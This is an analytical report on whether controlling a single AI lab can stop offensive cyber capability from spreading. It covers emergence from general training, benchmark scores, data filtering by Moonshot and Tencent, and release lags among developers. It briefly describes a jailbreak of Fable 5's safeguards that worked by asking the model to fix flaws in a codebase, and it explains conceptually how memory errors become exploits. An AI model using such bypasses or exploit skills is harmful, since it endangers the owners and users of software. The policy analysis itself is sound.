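# Whether controlling a single AI lab can stop dual-use capabilities from spreading

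## The question and the two ways of seeing the capability

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it would not release to the general public, largely because the model was skilled at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals from two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

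Both measures applied to the models of a single company, Anthropic, though *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Whether such a measure can keep the hacking ability from spreading depends on where the ability comes from. If only Anthropic can produce it, guarding Anthropic may be enough. If it comes from ordinary progress in training, other developers will get it too, and restricting one company's models needs a different justification.

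### What the models are and what hacking involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of the June order and its consequences for other countries, applies the term to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, but not to the narrow AI techniques that security products have used for years. Because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model rather than a specialised hacking program, withholding it also withholds its help with programming and research.

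Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and computer code, and each error slightly changes its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. Unlike pretraining, which relies on what people have already written down, reinforcement learning can reward a method that nobody wrote down, as long as a check can detect success.

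Programming suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can run the finished code to test whether it works. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes the fast progress in hacking partly to AI training favouring skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. In a description of only a few lines, Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on public web text, public and private datasets and text from other models, followed by substantial post-training meant to make it an assistant that behaves in line with the company's stated values. The description doesn't mention hacking, but it is so short that the omission is weak evidence about whether the model was trained to hack.

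Hacking starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the announcement of April 7, 2026, reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Using a flaw takes much more than knowing about it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof-of-concept, which shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, from a working exploit, which an attacker could use to cause harm. To write an exploit, the attacker first uses the flaw to gain small, reliable abilities, such as reading memory that should be out of reach, and then combines them until the machine runs the attacker's own code.

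Two of Anthropic's examples from April show the difference between finding a flaw and combining several into an attack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Offensive cyber capability covers both kinds of work, as well as the later step of moving from one machine to the next through a network.

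Defenders need these skills too. Someone who maintains a program has to read the same code and notice the same mistake before writing a fix, and an exploit can help them by proving which flaws are dangerous and need attention first. The April announcement mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Whoever finds a flaw like that can repair it or sell it. People call the capability dual-use because it serves both protective and harmful ends.

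The June order is an even clearer example. Anthropic understood that a way to bypass Fable 5's protections had prompted the order, and that the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A conscientious maintainer would make the same request. Defenders and attackers differ only in what they do next. The defender has to write a fix and get it onto users' machines, while the attacker needs just one machine that still lacks it.

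### An artefact to guard, or a by-product of training

One way to see the capability is as a transferable artefact, such as a weapon, a file or an exploit, that spreads only when someone passes it on or copies it. On this view, guarding whoever holds the artefact is enough to stop it from spreading. Nuclear weapons come closest to fitting this description. An AI model may explain how to enrich uranium, as CSIS points out, but it does not supply the centrifuges or fissile material that a state needs to build a bomb.

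Some security researchers would handle hacking ability this way. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes that developers treat offensive capability as a high-risk artefact and control its distribution. Developers would measure the offensive skill of each model version and assign it a tier that determines where it may run. The dangerous agent would stay inside a closed practice network, and only agents limited to detection, diagnosis and repair would be released. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) find the same idea behind current policy, which assumes that withholding a frontier model, or giving it only to selected partners, contains the capability, an assumption they think is wrong.

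The rival view is that hacking is an emergent capability, meaning one that models gain from training in general skills without being trained specifically for it. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, though the word "emergent" often suggests one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked these abilities since 2023 and reports both rapid improvement before Mythos Preview and a step up with that model.

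Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means carrying out long tasks with tools and little supervision. If that is right, another developer that trains a model hard enough on coding and reasoning will also end up with a model that is good at hacking, perhaps unintentionally, and without needing anything from Anthropic. Guarding Anthropic would then protect its own model but wouldn't stop other developers' models from gaining the same ability.

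Anthropic's sentence is a developer's account of its own product, and the only support given alongside it is that the model also has the highest scores on a range of coding tests. A model can be strong at both coding and offence without one having caused the other. Riegler and colleagues cite a more independent source, AISI's April 2026 evaluation of a second developer's model, which suggested that offensive skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That finding is tentative, and the claim still needs testing against what is known about training.

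The two pictures can also both be partly right. Even if training alone produces the ability, the trained model is stored as a file of parameters, and a thief who copies the file has the ability without having trained anything. A finished exploit is also a file that can be copied. So the artefact picture can be right about how a trained model spreads but wrong about where the next one comes from. Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more developers and users, happens through both copying and training.

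Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability depends on both the model and its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks on its results. In their view, part of the capability therefore lies outside any AI lab, with whoever can write a good harness, and no access rule stops a competent programmer from writing and sharing one. They still consider restrictions on models necessary, but not sufficient.

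On the emergent view, each developer that trains a strong enough model will produce the ability, but few can afford to train one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Someone who accepts the emergent view can therefore still hope to control the ability by restricting scarce inputs, but the restrictions would have to cover more than one lab.

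A model may learn virology from general training much as it learns hacking, but using that knowledge requires different resources. CSIS notes that progress in the life sciences still depends on materials and laboratories, so a government can control access to these even after the knowledge has spread. Hackers can conduct a whole operation online with computers, targets and an internet connection, and it is hard to see which of these a government could control.

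### Halting, delaying and limiting misuse

People who defend or attack the 2026 restrictions often mean different things by success. Halting diffusion means that nobody beyond the present holder gets the capability. Delaying it means accepting that others will get there but trying to lengthen the lag, the time between the first model to reach a given level and a later one that matches it. A developer can also try to limit who misuses one model, which does not affect anyone else's model.

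Anthropic's own statements are far more consistent with delaying the spread of these capabilities than with stopping it. In its April announcement, Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and in May Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the limited release as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models arrived.

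Fable 5 served the narrower aim of limiting misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and that Fable 5, the version for the general public, has much stronger safeguards, which make the model refuse, block or report harmful requests. Anthropic suspected that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, meaning a way of asking that gets round the safeguards, and it aimed to make each one either narrow in what it unlocks or very expensive to find. That is a sensible target for reducing misuse, but it is not enough for someone who wants a halt, since a determined attacker may be willing to pay.

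The purpose of the June order is less clear. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described an attempt to keep the technology from all foreign nationals, which suggests the aim was to stop or delay its spread abroad. But Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a jailbreak. American users could exploit the jailbreak too, so an order aimed at it would have little reason to exempt them. Officials may have feared that people abroad would misuse this particular model, which would explain both the concern about a jailbreak and the focus on foreign nationals. According to Anthropic, the letter itself gave no specifics.

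Whether a restriction has worked depends on its aim. If a rival matches the restricted model after eight months, the restriction has failed to halt the capability's spread but has delayed it by eight months, and one can ask what defenders did in that time. The safeguards on the original model may still work as well as before. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) centres its mathematical model of AI release on who is delayed. Withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other route to something comparable. A foreign intelligence service may have several routes, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may have none, so the restriction could delay the volunteer for longer.

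### What a halt would require

For control of one lab to stop the capability from spreading, all of the following would have to be true, and stay true:

- No other developer arrives independently. A rival that trains its own model to the same level ends the halt, and it does so most completely with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
- Nothing leaks from the controlled lab. Thieves may copy the parameters, and departing staff may carry methods to a competitor. Outsiders can also use distillation, in which they train their own model on the outputs of the restricted one so that it acquires some of the same abilities.
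- The lab's own gates hold. These gates are its access controls, the rules and technical measures that decide who may use a model and for what. They fail if an approved customer passes access on, or if a stranger finds a jailbreak that unlocks the dangerous abilities.

Commey offers a simple model of how these conditions combine. Each route to a substitute has a rate, λ, and an average wait of 1/λ years. A substitute arrives when the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the average wait for a substitute is one divided by the sum of the rates. For example, two routes that would each take two years on average have rates of 0.5 each, so together they produce a substitute after one year on average. Closing one of them completely raises the average wait to two years. To halt diffusion, a government would have to reduce every rate to zero, but reducing any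 one of them adds some delay.

The arithmetic relies on assumptions that will not fully hold in practice. One published discovery could speed up many developers at once, so the routes may not be independent. The result also depends on what counts as a substitute. As Commey notes, a model can be good enough to find vulnerabilities without being good enough to carry out an intrusion on its own, so a rival might end the halt for one part of hacking well before the rest.

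The evidence on each condition follows, starting with how hacking ability arises in training, because the chance that another developer's model will gain this ability independently depends more on that than on anything Anthropic does.

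## How hacking ability arises from general training, and whether it can be taken out

A model can pick up much of what hacking requires from the ordinary steps of making it a good programming assistant. The first step is training it to predict text, including public code and the record of changes to that code. When maintainers fix a flaw in an open-source project, the repository keeps the faulty version, the corrected one and usually a note explaining the change. Security researchers also publish long accounts of how they found a flaw and what an attacker could have done with it. Learning which mistakes programmers tend to make and what the corrected lines look like helps the model predict this text. OpenAI describes the training data for its GPT-5.6 model only in general terms, as diverse datasets that include public information from the internet. Such data will contain plenty of security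 writing unless someone removes it.

Reinforcement learning then gives the model practice working with code. In a typical exercise, the model gets a broken program and a set of tests, edits the code, and earns a reward if the tests pass. To succeed regularly, it has to work out what the program actually does, which may differ from what its author intended. Vulnerabilities come from that difference. Memory errors are especially easy to check automatically. AddressSanitizer, a standard testing tool, stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of its tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs from work with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all were real. They describe using AddressSanitizer to confirm findings and don't mention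 using it for training rewards, though a developer could use it for both.

Fixing real software takes many steps, so developers also train models on long tasks with tools. The model searches the code, runs it, reads the error, tries a change and runs it again. Anthropic's search for zero-days followed a similar process. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos Preview a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where that helped. It then either reported a bug or stated that there was none. Apart from the request, this is also how a programmer tracks down an ordinary fault.

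After diagnosing a bug, a programmer tries to restore the intended behaviour, while an attacker tries to produce some useful unintended behaviour and usually has to get past protections meant to prevent it. Ordinary programming gives little direct practice in getting past such protections, so we would most expect general training to fall short there.

### One memory error, repaired or exploited

Suppose a program stores ten customer records in an array, a row of ten numbered places, and someone requests a record by its number. The program should first check that the number is between one and ten. If the programmer forgot that check and the request is for record 5,000, a program written in a language such as C or C++ may calculate where that record would be and read or overwrite whatever is there. That could be another customer's data or data the program itself relies on to run.

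To repair this, a model has to detect that *n* comes from outside the program, that no code checks it, and that the memory beyond the tenth record belongs to something else. It can then add a line that rejects bad numbers. An attacker needs the same three facts, but must also work out what memory is within reach and whether changing it would alter what the program does next. A good maintainer does some of the attacker's work too, because testing the repair requires sending the program a bad number.

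OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an error of this kind in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 translates that code into a faster form and leaves out checks it can show are unnecessary. In one case it wrongly skipped a check when converting a value to an integer, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. V8 could then treat that number as a valid position in an array and omit the array's check too, which would let an attacker read or overwrite other objects' memory. OpenAI reported the flaw and Google fixed it. Fixing the flaw and exploiting it both require seeing that V8 worked with the wrong range for one number.

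OpenAI found that flaw with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had extra security training, so the case illustrates the overlap without showing that general training is enough. The old FFmpeg flaw is better evidence because Mythos Preview found it. FFmpeg splits each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table recording which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table could hold numbers only up to 65,535, and the program used 65,535 to mark parts not yet assigned to a slice, but the counter that numbered the slices had no such limit. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so in ordinary use no slice number was ever confused with that marker. To find the flaw, the model had to notice that two pieces of code used the same number to mean different things. Any developer who wants a competent programming assistant will train for that kind of understanding. However, Carlini and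 colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so the example supports the argument only for finding flaws, not for exploiting them.

### What the developers say, and what the scores can prove

The main evidence that the ability to exploit flaws emerged from general training is Anthropic's own statement. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

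The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training in hacking. A large set of programming exercises may well include security bugs to fix, or puzzles that involve breaking into a practice machine, even if nobody set out to train a hacker. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to see how much of this there was. Still, Anthropic's denial is direct, and it isn't obviously convenient, since saying that the product's most dangerous skill arose unintentionally makes the company look less in control.

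AISI, the British institute, was more careful when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said that *if* offensive cyber capability is emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* left out the "if" and presented the by-product account as AISI's view of the trend. The condition matters because AISI tested what a finished model could do, and such a test can show that a second developer's model is good at hacking but not what the developer trained it on.

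General and offensive skill have risen together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity for Astra, the general-purpose model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The security-testing company Irregular evaluated Astra with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous general model.

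There are at least three possible explanations for such a pattern. General skill may produce hacking skill, as Anthropic believes. More computing power and better training methods may instead improve both. Hacking ability would then still be a by-product for the purposes of control, because a rival who bought the computing power and learned the methods would gain both skills too. Or developers may have trained each new model on more security exercises and more programming exercises. In that case the scores would rise together even if neither skill helped the other, and a developer could stop the hacking score from rising by leaving out the security exercises. Part of the correlation also comes from the tests themselves, since hacking tests require writing code.

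Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a poor fit for the idea that hacking ability comes automatically with general skill. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that it scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks. But a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) summarised, put it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. However, The Decoder noted that K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connected the gap to allegations that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation might raise popular benchmark scores faster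 than the underlying skill.

The correlation is real, but it is fairly weak evidence for a causal claim. To get stronger evidence, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with security material and once without, and test both. Moonshot later published a similar experiment on K3's successor.

### A by-product need not arrive suddenly

The cause of a model's hacking ability does not determine how fast it appears, since the ability can grow slowly as a by-product of general training or jump suddenly through deliberate training.

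Mythos Preview seems to combine the two. Cheng and colleagues call its exploit development a "step-change" over earlier frontier models. A month before the April announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor's state in 29 more cases.

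A second test from the same researchers makes the change look much less abrupt. They ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from one, a basic crash, to five, complete control over what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest two grades around 250 to 275 times, and grade three once. Mythos Preview reached the lowest two grades 595 times, a little more than double. It also produced a handful of crashes at grades three and four and took complete control of ten targets, which Opus 4.6 never did.

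Steady progress in general skill can look like a sudden jump in hacking ability to someone who counts only completed attacks. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time completes the exploit with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A 50 per cent improvement at each step therefore produces nearly sixty times as many completed exploits. This calculation is simplified, because the steps of a real exploit aren't independent and a model can retry a failed one.

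The longer record also suggests fast growth more than a single leap. According to AISI, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming work, scored 76 per cent that November, five months before Mythos Preview came out.

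Whether controlling a single lab can work depends more on why hacking ability arises than on how quickly it does. If the ability is a by-product of general training, other developers will reach it too, whether gradually or in one step. The pace affects how much warning governments and defenders get. If a government waits for models to complete exploits before it acts, the last model before the dangerous one may have looked almost harmless by that measure.

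### What dedicated cyber training adds

OpenAI's products show that training a model specifically for hacking can add skill beyond what general training supplies. The company sells general models and, to approved security professionals, versions with additional cyber training. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's launch announcement of November 5, 2026, describes the newest of these versions as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that researchers set.

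The cyber models scored higher than the general models in every comparison reported here. The usual test is ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit in a controlled environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives GPT-6 Cyber a score of 48.5 per cent. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives the same figure, and 42.4 per cent for the general GPT-6 Astra. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds a test of finding weaknesses in websites, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* has three comparisons for an older pair of models.

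| Test | General model | Version with cyber training | Gain in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.55 | Neowin |
| SEC-bench Pro, June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 | Neowin |
| CyberGym, June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 | Neowin |
| ExploitGym, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 | The Insider |
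| Web penetration testing, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 32% | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 | ETV Bharat |

The June and November scores on ExploitGym aren't directly comparable, so comparisons within a row are safer. In August OpenAI moved the test to a new internal implementation and reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on it. Yet the later reports give GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1 per cent, below the 39.5 per cent that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June.

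Even within a row, part of the gain may come from greater willingness, because general models refuse many security requests and each refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI tested this with a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of them and the general GPT-5.6 Sol only 1.5 per cent. Much of what a buyer of the specialised version gets is therefore a model that refuses less. In November, Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, according to ETV Bharat, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. Because Astra attempted none of the tasks, the result doesn't show how skilled it is. But refusals don't explain the whole difference. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks that Astra did attempt, according to Help Net Security.

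Targeted training did not help everywhere. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. It also scored lower than Sol on ExploitBench, the harder of the two exploit tests, where the model has to develop a V8 flaw into a full exploit with more of the browser's protections switched on and less information about the flaw. Sol's lead on the harder test is a little surprising, though it narrowed when OpenAI allowed both models 600 turns instead of 300.

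On ExploitGym, Astra scored 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, so OpenAI gained more by moving to its next general model than by specialising GPT-5.6. OpenAI's risk assessments show a similar difference. Its top rating, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI said on August 7 that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and on August 10 that specialised training had not brought GPT-5.6-Cyber up to it.

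However, OpenAI has not said how much security material went into Astra's own training. If there was a lot, some of the gain between generations also came from targeted training. Reports of GPT-6 Cyber's results can also make specialisation look more powerful than it is. ETV Bharat relays OpenAI's comparison, in which GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits for Linux kernel flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 on the same testing system, but the two models differ in both generation and specialisation.

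The emergence claim still holds in a weaker form, in which general training produces most of the ability and dedicated training adds a useful amount. Even this weaker form is a problem for controlling a single lab, because a rival that never trains for hacking will have a model only somewhat worse at it than OpenAI's best, and will match OpenAI's present best about a generation later.

### Three ways of taking it out

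If developers can increase hacking ability by training for it, perhaps they can also reduce it. The mildest method is to leave out the dedicated cyber training. This costs nothing and probably doesn't harm the model's other skills, but it removes only what that training would have added. By the figures above, GPT-6 without it is Astra, which is still not a safe model.

Data filtering goes further. The developer removes security material from the text the model reads, and can also remove security exercises from reinforcement learning. A tutorial on writing exploits is easy to recognise. A repository in which someone added a missing length check is harder to classify, because it is both security material and an ordinary programming lesson. Filtering out such examples would remove material from which the model learns to write safe code, but leaving them in would also teach it what unsafe code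 looks like.

A deeper problem with filtering in software is that a model can work out what the filter removed. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days because nobody had known about these flaws before, so the model could not have been recalling the answers. No filter could have removed those flaws from the training data, but one might have removed the techniques for exploiting them. That would have some value, because a model can be good at finding flaws and very poor at exploiting them, as Opus 4.6 shows. But a model that practises on programs it can run, with automatic feedback when something breaks, may rediscover a technique it never read about.

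Filtering is more promising in biology. Much of what makes a model dangerous there consists of particular findings and laboratory procedures, published in a specialist literature that a filter can recognise. A model that wasn't trained on the result of an experiment usually can't deduce it, and it can't run the experiment inside a training environment either. No automatic check exists for whether a virus is more transmissible, whereas a crash can be used to reward a model for finding a memory error. Filtering biology also affects fewer users. Removing advanced virology makes a model less useful to virologists but leaves it about as good for everybody else, while a model that can't reason about faulty code is worse at one of the main jobs that customers buy it for. The advantage is only partial, since vaccine researchers need some of the same papers as a bioweapons programme.

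The third method, unlearning, trains the finished model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject but keeps its performance elsewhere. This takes much less computing than starting again with filtered data, and the developer can aim it at whatever the tests reveal. It has the same trouble separating harmful abilities from useful ones, though, because many of the parameters that help the model exploit a memory error are likely to help it fix one too. It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has erased an ability or only suppressed it, in which case a little further training may bring it back. That risk is tolerable while the model stays on the developer's own servers, but much less so for an open-weight model, which its users are free to retrain. Filtering is harder to undo, since anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model from the beginning.

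### The reduced models from Moonshot and Tencent

Two Chinese developers tried filtering the training data of large open models in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot announced one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning environments, and said the model kept its general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

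This comparison, which the correlations could not provide, gives fairly good support to the view that hacking ability is a by-product of general training. Filtering out the security material left the model with about nine-tenths of its score. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, K3, so the gain from one model to the next was larger than the loss from filtering. At OpenAI, the gain between models was similarly larger than the gain from specialised training.

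The filter may have missed much of what it was meant to remove, in which case less of the remaining ability comes from general training than it seems. The test may also understate how much filtering reduced the ability. The unfiltered model scored 90.5 per cent, and differences between models shrink when scores are that close to the maximum. The filtered version failed 19 per cent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 per cent, and the gap could be wider on harder tasks. A single score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would also hide the effect of filtering if it mainly hurts the later stages of building an exploit.

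The Indian Express noted that nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures when the company announced them. The filter's effect on programming is just as uncertain, because Moonshot said the model kept its general coding skills but published no comparison of the two versions on ordinary coding work. That comparison would be at least as interesting as the cyber score, because if the filter didn't weaken coding, other developers would have little excuse for not using one.

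Tencent followed in November with Hy4. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company restricted the cybersecurity content in training to "defensive" material and filtered out exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The report gives no scores with and without the filter, so the size of the effect is unknown. The filter may also make the model less useful for defensive work, because people who analyse malicious software depend on reverse engineering, and penetration testers break into systems at the owner's request to find weak points before attackers do.

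Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe recent models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba as having reduced offensive abilities and improved defensive ones. If outside tests confirm this, attack and defence are easier to separate than Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. As the article's title implies, the companies had a motive beyond caution, because China's government had just proposed restricting exports of such tools.

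Filtering by one developer does not change another's models, so it has the same weakness as guarding one lab when it comes to stopping diffusion, unless most of the developers who could reach this level of capability do it. Users can also undo some of the filtering, because the exploit write-ups that Tencent and Moonshot left out are still on the internet, and someone who downloads an open model can train it on them. Doing this with a model as large as K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot puts in the three-trillion-parameter class, takes powerful hardware, so the filter probably works better against a lone criminal than against a state.

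Moonshot's goal is modest in any case. The company said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That rules out an open model that hacks better than any existing model, but allows one that hacks as well as the best closed model. The permitted level therefore rises whenever another developer builds a model that hacks better.

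## How soon other developers reach the same level

Suppose three developers release models with a given level of hacking ability on dates t₁, t₂ and t₃, in that order. Without restrictions, the public gets the ability at t₁. If a government restricts only the first developer's model, the public gets the ability at t₂, a delay of t₂ − t₁. Tightening that restriction can't lengthen the delay. Restricting the first two developers' models moves the date to t₃.

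This assumes the later developers don't depend on the first. If the second developer needed outputs or methods from the first developer's model, the restriction would delay t₂ too. Announcing the ability might bring t₂ forward by showing rivals that it is possible.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on April 23 (t₂ − t₁ = 16 days), according to a table of models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published them after two weeks of safety evaluation, so t₃ is about August 28, 143 days after Anthropic's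 announcement.

If the three models are equally capable, restricting Anthropic alone delayed public access by 16 days, and restricting OpenAI as well would have added another 127. But OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers behind safeguards, whereas users of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can remove its safeguards. The delay for criminals is therefore about 143 days if OpenAI's safeguards stop them and 16 days if they don't.

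Developers also have an ability in-house before they release it. Anthropic had already found thousands of zero-days with Mythos Preview by April 7, so it must have had a working version well before then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, which is far too little time to train and test a frontier model, so GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished on April 7. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have caught up by copying Mythos Preview, which supports the assumption of independence for t₂. Z.ai had more time to borrow from American models in the 143 days before GLM-5.3, but whether it used their outputs is a separate question. Release dates determine when outsiders get access, while in-house dates matter most for theft and for what a developer's own staff could do.

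### How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos Preview

The 16-day figure is right only if GPT-5.5 reached Mythos Preview's level. The evidence that it did comes mainly from AISI, which gave both models 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder reports that on the hardest, "expert" tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Both did far better than GPT-5.4 (52.4 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6 per cent).

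AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. The model starts without credentials and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers a later report, in which the counts had risen to three for GPT-5.5 and six for Mythos Preview.

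The new count for Mythos Preview comes from a different version of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some early comparisons used an earlier internal version, and that AISI later tested the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. One extra success for GPT-5.5 is too small a change to mean much. Even six successes against three isn't strong evidence of a gap, because two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the April version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that range even once.

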